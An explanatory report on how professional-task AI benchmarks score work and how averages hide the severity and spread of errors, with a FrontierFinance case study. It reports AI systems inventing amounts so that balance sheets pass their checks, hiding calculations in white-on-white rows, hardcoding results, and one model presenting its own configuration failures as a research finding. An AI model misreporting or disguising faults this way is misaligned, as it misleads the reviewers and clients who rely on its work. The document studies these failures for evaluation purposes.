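# Reporting the severity and variance of AI errors in professional-task benchmarks

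## What professional-task benchmarks measure and what one score leaves out

A professional-task benchmark is a fixed set of work assignments on which researchers test AI systems. The assignments come from occupations such as accounting, law, medicine and engineering, and each requires a product that a client or employer could use, such as a tax return, a spreadsheet model or a circuit board layout. Benchmarks range from FrontierFinance, which covers only financial modelling, to OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations.

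People usually quote a benchmark result as one number, the headline score, which may be an average, a pass rate or a win rate over all the tasks. It is a fair summary of how much a system gets right overall. But a good average across fifty other tax returns does little for a client whose own return contains an error that brings a penalty. Two systems with the same headline score can differ considerably in how bad their failures are, and in where and how often those failures occur.

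### What a benchmark consists of

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out delegated work, divides this work into parts that also describe a benchmark. A task sets out the objective, the constraints and what counts as done. A workspace holds the files, records and applications. The system produces an outcome, or deliverable, and a grader checks it against the task. The system consists of an AI model and a harness, the software that supplies the model with context and carries out its actions. Leaderboards therefore often list a model together with its harness.

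The tax edition of Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) shows how closely benchmark assignments can resemble office work. It has 50 assignments and 1,789 files, with a median of 30 files per assignment. Most files are PDFs, such as old returns and notices from the tax authority, but one is a photograph of a handwritten receipt. In one assignment, a client that services silos believes it operates only in Alabama, so it does not know to ask about the four other states where its dispatch log shows crews at work. Tax experts wrote the assignments, the expected outcomes and the grading criteria.

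The grader may be a program, a human expert or an LLM judge, which is a language model that stands in for the expert. Programs suit work with a checkable answer. For example, in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which Berkeley researchers co-lead, programs compare each deliverable with a hidden reference solution. Advice and prose need an expert or an LLM judge, and either can misgrade them.

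### One memo under three scoring methods

Suppose an employee of a start-up has just received 100,000 restricted shares, which become fully hers over four years, and wants a memo on the tax. Under US law, she can pay income tax now on what the shares are worth today, say $10,000, or pay year by year on what they are worth as she earns them, which could be fifty times as much. To pay now, she must file an election with the tax authority within 30 days of receiving the shares, and there is no remedy for a late filing. An AI system writes her a clear memo that explains the choice, works out both tax bills, warns that she will not get the tax back if she leaves early, and recommends the election, but does not mention the 30-day deadline.

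Leaving out something the task required is an error of omission. The memo is also a silent failure because it looks finished but contains a disqualifying fault.

A rubric is a list of criteria with points, which experts write in advance. If the rubric has 25 criteria worth one point each, a memo that omits the deadline but meets the other 24 scores 96%. A memo that includes the deadline but has an error in one table receives the same score. The expert can assign more points to the deadline, but even if it is worth a fifth of the total, the memo that omits it still scores 80%.

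Preference scoring compares the AI's work with a human's. On GDPval, according to the research institute Epoch AI, an expert sees the task and two unlabelled deliverables and ranks them, which gives the model a win, a tie or a loss. Suppose the accountant's memo is curt and half a page long, and opens with the client's filing deadline. A grader who has the deadline in mind will choose the accountant's memo, but a hurried one may well choose the AI's because it reads better. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the AI wins. GDPval's public leaderboard gives one figure for wins alone and another for wins plus ties, so a quoted win rate is hard to interpret without knowing which it is. Both figures count all losses equally, whether the AI's memo would have cost the client a fortune or only had an ugly layout.

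Under pass-or-fail scoring, the memo's result depends on the pass mark. Surge AI passes an attempt that meets at least 95% of the criteria, so the memo, at 96%, would pass. It would fail under an all-pass rule, which requires every criterion and gives no partial credit. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which a system meets every criterion. The memo would also fail if the rubric made the deadline a gating condition, a requirement that invalidates the whole piece of work when it is not met. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, applies a gating condition in its version of a legal benchmark. Work that contains a material hallucination (an invented fact or source) gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

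Strict rules can also hide differences between answers. In Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, which tests models on long professional documents, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answered a question about the genetics of Ehlers–Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder. The answer met 10 of 11 criteria but failed because it listed a related condition as a separate subtype. An all-pass rule gives it the same score as the share memo or a blank page.

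### Severity, variance and systemic error

Severity is how much harm or repair cost an error would cause if someone used the work as delivered. It belongs to the error and its consequences, so points lost are only a rough guide to it. Evaluators can get at it by asking experts whether they would sooner correct a deliverable or start again; the share they would redo from scratch is the rebuild rate. Where costs are known, one can compute an expected loss,

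L = Σ pᵢcᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of error type i and cᵢ is its cost. If 2% of memos omit a deadline and each omission costs $50,000, that error alone adds $1,000 to the expected loss of every memo. A typo in half of them, at $5 apiece to fix, adds $2.50.

The other properties concern how errors are distributed, how they arise and how graders judge them. These are easy to confuse because they tend to occur together, but an example can help distinguish them. An accounting firm might give an AI system a hundred client files, have it process each file five times, and ask two partners to grade every result.

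Errors could be severe without the other problems. For example, each client's file could contain one ruinous fault, unrelated to the faults in other clients' files, that the system repeats in all five runs. The quality of the work would then be uniformly terrible.

Between-task variance is how much quality differs from one task to another. The firm would see only this kind of variance if, on every run, memos on personal returns were excellent and those on partnerships were clumsy in various harmless ways. Real systems vary a lot between tasks. In *GDPx*, the launch report for a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led in chip design and quantitative trading, while almost every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks. This unevenness is commonly called "jagged". Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged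 AGI*, applied the word to Anthropic's newest model, though he considered its work often expert, and added that the weak spots are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations.

Run-to-run variance is how much quality differs when a system repeats the same task. If four attempts at every client's file were clean and the fifth had a few typos, the firm would see run-to-run variance, but no file would be harder than another and the errors wouldn't lose anyone money.

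Scores can also vary because graders disagree. The hundred memos could be equally good in every run, and the scores would still vary if one partner gave them nine out of ten for brevity and another gave them six for the same reason. Such disagreement is more likely for some kinds of work than others. In the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance projects, evaluators sometimes preferred AI-made logos to human ones. A researcher on the project attributed this partly to the subjectivity of such work (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*).

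In one of its two senses, a "systemic error" is an error that spreads through a piece of work because everything after it depends on it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a case in *We tried to automate Epoch*, which tested AI on their own institute's work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment, allowed the models it was testing too few tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models can do. An error can also spread without being severe. If each of a firm's workbooks had a different input wrong by a dollar, every total that depended on that input would be off by a dollar, which is too little to matter.

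In the other sense, an error recurs across many pieces of work for the same reason. A system that cites the tax code in an outdated format in every memo has a recurring error that is harmless, does not spread, and never varies. A recurring error can also be serious. Surge AI describes a client who wanted to know whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date was fine, but after August 2027 she could lose a tax exclusion worth up to $250,000. OpenAI's Astra failed to identify that deadline in all five attempts, while Opus 5.5 identified it every time. Neither model varied between runs on this point, so someone who reran Astra to check its advice would only have become more confident in it. Five runs of one case cannot show whether Astra would miss similar deadlines for other clients.

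### Where current systems stand

The best models of late 2026 score from about 10% to about 80% on professional-task benchmarks, depending on the tasks and the pass mark. When GDPx launched in early November, the best score was 12%. By 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported 19.3% for OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

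| Benchmark | What the score counts | Best result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAYJOB: Tax, 50 assignments | Attempts that meet at least 95% of criteria | 10.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | Surge AI |
| GDPx, 206 tasks | Mixed; finance and law are pass or fail | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Kan and colleagues |
| GDP.pdf | Attempts that meet every criterion | 33.4% (Gemini 4 Neon) | Artificial Analysis |
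| Agents' Last Exam v1.1, 122 tasks | Tasks fully completed | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | Snorkel AI |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1, same run | Average with partial credit | 77.4% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | Snorkel AI |
| Epoch AI's own work tasks | Share of rubric items met | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | Hong and colleagues |

The two rows for Agents' Last Exam describe the same deliverables and differ by more than thirty points only because one includes partial credit. The gap was wider when Surge AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on GDP.pdf. The model met 76.76% of criteria on average but met every criterion on only 25% of tasks.

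Completion rates and partial-credit scores are more informative together than separately. On the Agents' Last Exam leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 30.3% of tasks and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, a Chinese model, completed 29.5% in the same harness. With partial credit, MiniMax leads by 58.9% to 48.4%. If a completed task earns full marks, Sol earned about 26% of the available marks on average on the tasks it failed, and MiniMax earned about 42%, so MiniMax's failures were considerably closer to a pass. These averages still don't measure severity, because a severe error can lose few marks, as in the share memo, which missed full marks by one point in 25.

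Scores also depend on the choice of tasks. With the same harness and effort setting, Opus 5.5 completed 38.2% of the 147 public tasks in the archived first version of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* and 43.4% of the 122 in the current version. Scores are far higher on GDPval than on GDPx. The top score on Mercor's *GDPval* leaderboard is 79.9% on the 220 public tasks. In comparisons with human professionals, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model now a year old, won or tied about 70% of the time. Blockchain News used that figure in its headline, *GPT-5.2 Achieves 70% Expert Preference in GDPval Benchmark*.

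GDPx scores are low partly by design. The benchmark's makers looked for tasks that frontier models mostly fail, in fields they expect to be the most valuable, so 19.3% is not an estimate of the share of ordinary office work that AI can do. Safety filters also lower some scores, because a model that declines a biology or cybersecurity task scores zero on it. A refusal therefore receives the same score as a confident wrong answer, although a client would notice the refusal immediately.

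Models are improving quickly on most of these tests. In July, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported a best result of 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam, though on a much larger set of tasks. Epoch AI holds models to the standard it expects of its own staff, and so far none of the six models tested in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) has met it. That result excludes a basic charting task, which Hong and colleagues had earlier dropped because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping solved tasks lowers the average score.

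## How a small average gap can hide a high failure rate

Suppose human experts average 77 points out of 100 on a set of 100 tasks, and an AI system averages 71. Those averages could mean that the system's work is slightly worse than the experts' on every task, or that it is as good as theirs on most tasks and useless on about one in eight.

### The usability line

Professional work often has a line below which nobody can use it, because fixing it would take longer than starting again or because acting on it would do harm. Put that line at 50 points, and suppose the experts always clear it. One AI system scores 78 on 88 of the tasks, which is a point above the experts' average, and 20 on the other 12. Its average is

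(88 × 78 + 12 × 20) / 100 ≈ 71,

and it fails 12% of the time. A second system scores 71 on every task, so it has the same average and never fails. A third could score 100 on 43 tasks and 49 on the other 57. It would also average 71, and it would fail more often than not.

A wider spread of scores can raise the failure rate even without a separate cluster of terrible scores. Suppose the experts' scores follow a bell curve around 77 with a standard deviation of 9 points. About 0.13% of scores then fall below 50. If the whole curve moves down to 71 and keeps its width, about 1% do. If the standard deviation also doubles to 18, about 12% do. The six-point drop in the average adds about one percentage point to the failure rate, and the wider spread adds another eleven.

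Consistency helps only if the scores are high enough. A client who requires a score of at least 75 would reject everything from the system that always scores 71 but accept 88% of the work from the system that sometimes scores 20.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) applied cutoffs of this kind to real ratings. Workers experienced in the relevant jobs gave AI output more than 17,000 ratings, from 1 (start again from scratch) to 9 (superior quality with no edits). A 7 meant that a manager would find the work minimally sufficient without edits. For a task that takes a person an hour, the fitted curves put the success rate at about 63% with a cutoff of 7, 52% with a cutoff of 8 and 28% with a cutoff of 9. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would do better, but the choice of cutoff would still matter. Mertens and colleagues projected success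 rates of 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029 with the cutoff at 7. They expected near-perfect rates to take several years more, which matters most for jobs that tolerate few errors.

Like an all-pass rule, these success rates count all failures equally, whether the work needed minor edits or a complete redo.

### Expected loss

Weighting each kind of error by its cost distinguishes those failures and gives the expected loss. Suppose minor errors cost $200 and severe ones cost $500,000. System A makes minor errors in 20% of jobs and severe ones in 0.1%, while System B makes minor errors in 40% and severe ones in 0.01%. If no job contains both kinds of error, the two systems compare as follows.

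| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs without any error | 79.9% | 59.99% |
| Chance of losing at least $200 | 20.1% | 40.01% |
| Chance of losing $500,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Expected loss from minor errors | $40 | $80 |
| Expected loss from severe errors | $500 | $50 |
| Total expected loss per job | $540 | $130 |

System A is right far more often, but its errors cost about four times as much in total. A benchmark of 100 tasks would probably not show the difference in cost, because about nine times in ten neither system would make a severe error and A would lead by about 80% to 60%.

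Systems A and B have the same expected loss when a severe error costs about $44,000. A is the better choice if it costs less, and B if it costs more. Anyone who prefers one system is therefore assuming, at least implicitly, that a severe error costs more or less than that amount.

Severity scales can hide how much worse severe errors are than minor ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) weights rule violations by AI agents at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. Its safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average weight of violations. If the minor errors above counted as low severity and the severe ones as high, A would score 0.949 and B 0.900, so A would look safer. The scale treats a high-severity violation as four times as bad as a low-severity one, but in this example it is 2,500 times as bad.

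### Repeated use

A user who relies on a system for months faces more risk than the rate per job suggests. If each job carries a probability p of a severe error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in n jobs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 2% and 50 jobs, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The chance passes one half at the 35th job, and by the 250th it is above 99%. (For repeats of a single task, researchers use a related measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.)

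Errors are often correlated, because a system that mishandles one job tends to mishandle similar jobs too. The average is still one severe error in 50 jobs, but the errors are concentrated among fewer users. Suppose the 50 jobs come in five batches of ten similar jobs, and each batch has a 2% chance of a severe error in every job and otherwise has none. The chance of any severe error falls to about 10%, but a user who has one will have at least ten. If all 50 jobs have the same outcome, there is a 2% chance of 50 severe errors and a 98% chance of none.

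When errors are correlated, the average rate also may not apply to a particular user. Suppose a system makes a severe error on every partnership return and gets every other return right. If partnerships make up 2% of the benchmark, its severe error rate is 2%, but an accountant who handles only partnerships would see it fail on every return.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

Expected loss is also an average, so it can mislead in the same way as an average score. A 0.1% chance of losing $500,000 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $500. A small accounting practice could cover the $500 by raising its fees, but a claim for $500,000 might put it out of business.

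Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, made this objection to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. They were engineers who worked on nuclear safety, and they began with three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? What are the consequences if it does? The answers form a list of triplets,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)},

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage. In their definition the risk is the whole list. (People sometimes credit them with the formula they rejected. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, cite them for the product of probability and severity.)

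An analyst can sort the list by damage and add up the probabilities from the worst scenario downwards. The result is a risk curve, which gives the chance of losing at least a given amount. In the table above, the rows for $200 and $500,000 are points on such curves. A's curve is below B's at $200 and above it at $500,000. Kaplan and Garrick argued that when two curves cross like this, neither risk is simply larger. An analyst can force a ranking by assigning a value to each level of damage and averaging, but this loses a great deal of information. Kaplan and Garrick suggested showing the decision-maker both curves and asking whether the safer option is worth its extra price.

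They also allowed for two kinds of ignorance that affect AI benchmarks. One is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, which they represented with a family of curves instead of a single curve. If a system has completed 100 jobs without a severe error, its true rate of severe errors could be 0.01% or 1%. A system with a 1% rate would complete 100 jobs without a severe error more than a third of the time.

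A list of risk scenarios leaves out those the analyst has not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick put these in an extra category and estimated its probability from the fact that none of them had happened yet. Rubrics have the same gap because experts write criteria for the faults they anticipate.

### Separate limits on severe failures

Safety engineers often avoid the problem of combining small and large harms by setting a separate limit for each level of severity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, sorts failures into five classes by their effects. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits for the average probability of each failure condition.

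| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 1 in 1 billion |

A manufacturer therefore can't make up for unreliable flight controls with an excellent entertainment system. It also can't average a risk over the whole flight. If a failure matters only during landing, its rate during landing has to meet the limit, and the hours of cruising don't count. The equivalent for an AI benchmark would be a separate limit for partnership returns that applies however well the system handles personal ones.

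The billion-to-one figure comes from rough estimates that British regulators made in the 1960s, when they were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those to the aircraft's systems, so they set a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all system failures combined. They then assumed that the systems could cause a catastrophe in at most 100 ways and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one per billion for each. The FAA still uses the number, but it does not accept a calculation that meets it if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

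The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Designers therefore build aircraft so that a catastrophe would take more than one failure. If a hidden fault is present a thousandth of the time, and a second part fails once in a million hours, both go wrong together about once in a billion hours. This holds only if the failures are independent, and the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

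The International Electrotechnical Commission (2003) has a similar requirement for chemical plants and other process industries. Designers must consider, for example, whether a blockage in the relief valves could also affect the sensors meant to detect trouble. Similarly, a single cause could lead an AI system to omit a deadline and an LLM judge to overlook the omission.

The industrial rules also permit fewer failures where the danger is greater. They grade emergency systems, such as automatic shut-offs, on four levels. According to a chart by the instrument maker PR electronics, a system at the strictest level may fail no more than about once in every 10,000 times the plant needs it.

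Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) combines limits with averages. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn, a plant had to reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. For lesser risks, the plant had to adopt a safety measure unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Regulators can consider a ban in extreme cases, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives the example of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very difficult to contain.

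A limit on how often severe errors occur is useful when people can't agree on the full cost of one. A firm that refused any system that makes $500,000 errors more than once in 5,000 jobs would reject System A and accept System B. Rabanser and colleagues apply the same principle to AI agents. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get a good average.

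### When the average is a fair guide

For much office work, the average cost of errors is good enough to plan with. Suppose a system makes only System A's minor errors, which cost $200 each and occur independently in 20% of jobs. Over 1,000 jobs the expected cost is $40,000, and the actual cost will be within about $5,000 of that 19 times out of 20, so a manager can budget from the average alone. The average becomes a poor forecast if A's severe errors are added, because there is a 37% chance that none occurs in 1,000 jobs and a 26% chance that two or more do, which would cost at least $1 million.

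Even severe errors average out for a large enough organisation. An insurer that covers 100,000 of A's jobs can expect to pay about $54 million, and the total will usually be within $10 million of that if the errors are independent. After research questioned the practice of giving extra weight to large accidents, HSE made the expected number of deaths its preferred measure of the risk to society, even for accidents that could kill many people. These arguments support using average loss, but they support using an average score only if points lost are roughly proportional to money lost, as they might be when every criterion in a rubric costs about the same to fix.

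Visible errors are also much less of a problem than hidden ones. Suppose an accountant charges $1,000 for a job, and the system that fails on 12 tasks in 100 costs $10. If the client can recognise every unusable result and send it to the accountant, the average cost per job is $130 plus the cost of checking the work, so a 12% failure rate is quite tolerable. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about AI coding assistants, which became popular despite their imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

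In practice, systems with higher average scores may also fail less often. This is true of any two systems whose scores have the same spread and shape, wherever the threshold for failure is set. Rabanser and colleagues found some sign that capability and safety improve together. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on simulated customer-service work, and the most capable model from each company followed the rules best. Most violations were of low or moderate severity. But the test had only 26 tasks and used an LLM judge, so it could easily have missed a severe error that occurs once in 1,000 jobs.

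Comparing the AI system with people can also weaken the case against averages. The example at the start of this section assumed that the experts never score below 50. If they instead score 20 on ten tasks and about 83 on the other 90, they still average 77, but they fail 10% of the time, compared with 12% for the AI system. The six-point gap in averages then summarizes the difference fairly, and reporting only the AI system's failure rate would mislead readers more than reporting the averages.

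Kaplan and Garrick insisted on this kind of comparison. They held that a risk is acceptable or unacceptable only in relation to the costs, benefits and risks of the alternatives. They pointed out that a critic who rejects nuclear reactors because nobody can list every possible accident has the same difficulty with whatever replaces the reactors. Many people have no expert to consult in place of an AI system. The employee with the restricted shares might not be able to afford an accountant, and might then never hear of the tax election. A memo that mentions the election but omits the deadline would at least give her something to look up.

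## A financial modelling test where a six-point gap hid unusable work

In April 2026, researchers at Kensho, the AI arm of S&P Global, released FrontierFinance, a set of 25 financial modelling tasks. Human experts did ten of them and averaged 77.2%. On the same ten, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 70.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 61.8%. One of the experts' ten workbooks needed rebuilding, as did two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's.

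### The tasks and the rubric

A financial model is a workbook that calculates a company's future results, value or ability to repay debt from a set of assumptions. FrontierFinance has five tasks for each of five types of model. A three-statement model forecasts a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement so that they agree. A discounted cash flow model values a business by the cash it is expected to produce. A merger model shows whether a combined company would earn more or less per share. A lender model shows whether a borrower can repay. A leveraged buyout model calculates the return on buying a company largely with borrowed money.

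One buyout task concerns the games company Electronic Arts. The buyer pays $210 a share for 260 million shares, or $54.6 billion, and borrows $18 billion. The workbook has to take past results from the company's official filings, forecast the next five years, use spare cash to repay the debt and calculate the investors' return. It also has to handle a loop, because interest depends on the debt, the debt depends on how much spare cash has repaid it, and spare cash depends on the interest. Excel can solve this by recalculating until the figures settle, and the task requires a switch that turns the loop off. The task also requires a slide presentation.

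The experts had two to five years' experience in finance and worked from the same task description and rubric as the AI systems. They took an average of 18.3 hours per task, ranging from 6.5 to 35. Over all 25 tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged about an hour and $15 per task, and Opus 4.6 averaged about 40 minutes and $16.

The rubrics deduct more points for mistakes that take longer to repair. The buyout rubric allots 50 points to the accuracy of the historical figures. It deducts 10 of them for rounding slips in minor items and 40 for an error in revenue or net income. A workbook that uses the wrong filing or the wrong financial year scores zero.

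A single zero would have pushed its group's standard deviation above 20 points, so none of the thirty scores was a zero. The workbooks that needed rebuilding therefore all earned partial credit, and they lowered the averages much less than zeros would have.

Apart from the gating condition, the score is a sum of points, so a serious fault can lower the score only slightly. The buyout rubric has 940 points. If a system typed in the interest payments as fixed numbers instead of calculating them from the debt, it would lose 25 points for the broken link, 30 for the interest calculation and 20 for the missing switch. With everything else perfect, the workbook would still score 92%, although its interest payments would stay the same if the buyer borrowed twice as much. The presentation is worth 180 points, more than twice the 75 lost to this fault.

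### The scores on ten tasks

| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Standard deviation across tasks | About 6 points | About 9 points | About 15 points |
| Workbooks that needed rebuilding | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 95% interval for the rebuild rate | 0.3% to 45% | 3% to 56% | 26% to 88% |

GPT-5.4 beat the human expert on three of the ten tasks. It did worst on a three-statement model of Rackspace Technology, a cloud computing company, where it scored 49.2 and the expert scored 77.4. That task accounts for about 45% of the total gap between GPT-5.4 and the experts, and for most of the extra spread in GPT-5.4's scores. On the other nine tasks, the average gap is about 3.9 points, and GPT-5.4's scores vary about as little as the experts' do.

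Ten tasks are too few to measure a six-point gap well. The task-by-task differences between the experts and GPT-5.4 have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Over ten tasks, that gives a standard error of about 3.5 points and a 95% interval for the average gap of roughly −1.6 to 14.1. On tasks like these, GPT-5.4 could be slightly better than the experts or 14 points worse. The gap between the experts and Opus 4.6 is 15.4 points. Treating the two sets of scores as independent gives a rough interval of about 4 to 27, which excludes zero.

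The rebuild counts lead to the same conclusion. Humans and GPT-5.4 had three rebuilds between them. If those three had fallen at random among their twenty workbooks, GPT-5.4 would have had at least two of them half the time. Humans and Opus 4.6 had seven between them, and Opus 4.6 would have had six or more by chance only about 3% of the time.

The comparison with humans also has a weakness that more tasks would not fix. A finance expert graded the human workbooks, but trained annotators graded the AI ones, with a finance analyst checking their scorecards. The annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert's, which is very high. But it would be just as high if the annotators had marked everything five points lower. (An LLM judge was more generous than either, and gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% on all 25 tasks.)

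### What was wrong with the AI workbooks

Both systems were good at extracting figures from company filings and at the intermediate reasoning. Most of their serious faults were in how they connected the figures.

Some formulas combined unrelated quantities, and some forecasts drew on the wrong year. Neither system could correctly build circular calculations like the one between interest and debt. Both also often hardcoded results, typing in a number where there should be a formula. A hardcoded workbook can look finished, but its results don't update when a manager changes the growth rate.

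Sometimes the systems' output hid the problem. One workbook used about 88 hidden rows, with white text on a white background and some labels missing, to do what Excel's built-in data table feature does. In others, the balance sheets balanced only because the system had inserted implausible, invented amounts. A balance sheet lists what a company owns and how it paid for it, and the two sides must be equal, so analysts use the match to check for errors elsewhere. An invented amount makes the check pass without fixing those errors, a silent failure that could easily lead a reviewer to stop looking.

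There were also errors of omission. Both systems left out some of the checks, calculation methods and layout that the task required.

The human experts' workbooks, by contrast, were mechanically sound, but their forecasts were sometimes crude. An expert might assume that a cost would stay at a fixed percentage of sales, or average the last few years and ignore an obvious trend. Assumptions like these can make a valuation badly wrong, but a colleague who disagrees with one can change it, and the workbook will recalculate. This helps explain how two workbooks could lose similar numbers of points but need very different amounts of repair.

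Hardcoding also occurred outside FrontierFinance. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 18 AI agents on building whole financial workbooks. The versions of Claude and ChatGPT that work inside Excel frequently hardcoded values, as did ChatGPT Pro. The values were usually right, so the systems could evidently do the calculations but did them outside the spreadsheet. In a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, Claude's web version pasted in correct results without the formulas behind them. A grader who compared only the numbers with a reference answer would have given it full marks.

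A better test is to change an input and see what happens. *BLUEFIN* (Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, 2026) includes such checks in the rubrics for its spreadsheet tasks. One check is whether raising an interest rate from 2.5% to 3.5% brings the year's interest bill to $2,065 million. The strongest models averaged less than 50% on the benchmark's 131 tasks and were especially weak on checks of this kind.

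### How one wrong reference spreads

A mistake as small as a wrong cell reference can affect a whole workbook. Suppose a company had sales of $90 million two years ago and $100 million last year. An investor expects sales to grow by 5% a year and profit to be a fifth of sales. In five years the company should be worth eight times its annual profit, and it will still owe $120 million. The investor can buy all its shares today for $42 million.

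The formula for the first forecast year should start from last year's sales. Suppose it points one column to the left, to sales from the year before that. Every later year builds on the first, so the error carries through to the end of the forecast.

| | Correct reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in year 1 | $105.0 million | $94.5 million |
| Sales in year 5 | $127.6 million | $114.9 million |
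| Profit in year 5 | $25.5 million | $23.0 million |
| Value of the company | $204.2 million | $183.8 million |
| Value of the shares, after debt | $84.2 million | $63.8 million |
| Investor's return per year | 14.9% | 8.7% |

One wrong reference has produced 13 wrong cells: five for sales, five for profit, two for value and one for the return. Sales are 10% too low, but the value of the shares is 24% too low because the debt stays the same. An investor who requires a 12% annual return would turn down a good deal. The usual checks don't catch the error because the figures they compare all rest on the same wrong sales number, so they agree.

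This error is systemic because it spreads through one piece of work, but it takes only seconds to repair once someone finds it, since correcting the reference also corrects the other 12 cells. In a hardcoded workbook, neither errors nor corrections would spread, and someone would have to build the formulas from scratch. The number of wrong cells is therefore a poor guide to severity.

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) offers some evidence of how far errors spread. When an AI system builds a workbook from scratch, the benchmark scores formulas and numbers separately. A formula passes if it points to the right cells, even if those cells contain wrong values. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 89% on formulas but only 64% on numbers. Some of the wrong numbers may be incorrect inputs rather than errors carried over from other cells, but the results by task type are also consistent with errors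 spreading. Fable 5.1 scored 70% on both buyout and discounted cash flow models, which are long chains of linked calculations, and 87% on summaries of company data, where errors tend to stay in one place.

Scores also fall as tasks get harder and their chains get longer. In tests by Yen and colleagues, the best score was 92.4 out of 100 on tasks that need little financial expertise and 72.6 on tasks that a recent graduate could not do without help.

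Some wrong references have no effect at first. One task asked for profit over the previous four quarters, updated every quarter. Claude's web version added up a window that was off by one quarter, but the quarters were so similar that it still reached the expected answer. Someone who later entered a very good or very bad quarter would get a wrong total from a workbook that had seemed reliable.

FrontierFinance's comparison with human experts is valuable because people make these mistakes too. Kundurthy and colleagues cite an audit in which researchers found 117 errors in 50 spreadsheets in everyday business use. The errors affected between 0.8% and 1.8% of formula cells, and the largest had a $100 million impact. If errors occurred independently at those rates, a result that depended on 100 formula cells would have a 55% to 84% chance of relying on at least one error. A formula error also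 contributed to JPMorgan's "London Whale" trading loss of more than $6 billion.

### Whether six points is a critical threshold

FrontierFinance concludes that even a gap of about 6% from human experts marks "a critical threshold in professional utility". Its results don't establish this. If the threshold were at six points, we would expect rebuilds to become much more common at about that distance from the human average. But GPT-5.4 was 6.3 points behind and had one more rebuild than the experts. Opus 4.6 was another nine points behind and had four more than GPT-5.4. If there is a threshold, these figures suggest that it lies between the two systems' scores, though three averages can't locate it.

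Opus 4.6 is better evidence that an average can hide unusable work. Six of its ten workbooks needed rebuilding, yet it earned 80% as many points as the experts, so a reader of the headline scores might expect its work to be about four-fifths as good as theirs.

Even then, the AI systems could save time. If an expert rebuilds each unusable workbook in the average 18.3 hours, rebuilding adds an average of 3.7 hours per task for GPT-5.4 and 11 hours for Opus 4.6. A human workbook takes 18.3 hours to build, and rebuilding one in ten adds an average of 1.8 hours per task. Experts could therefore spend about 16 hours per task on extra checking and repairs with GPT-5.4, or about nine with Opus 4.6, before the time saving disappeared. The saving depends on the reviewer recognising the unusable workbooks, which hidden rows and invented balancing amounts make harder.

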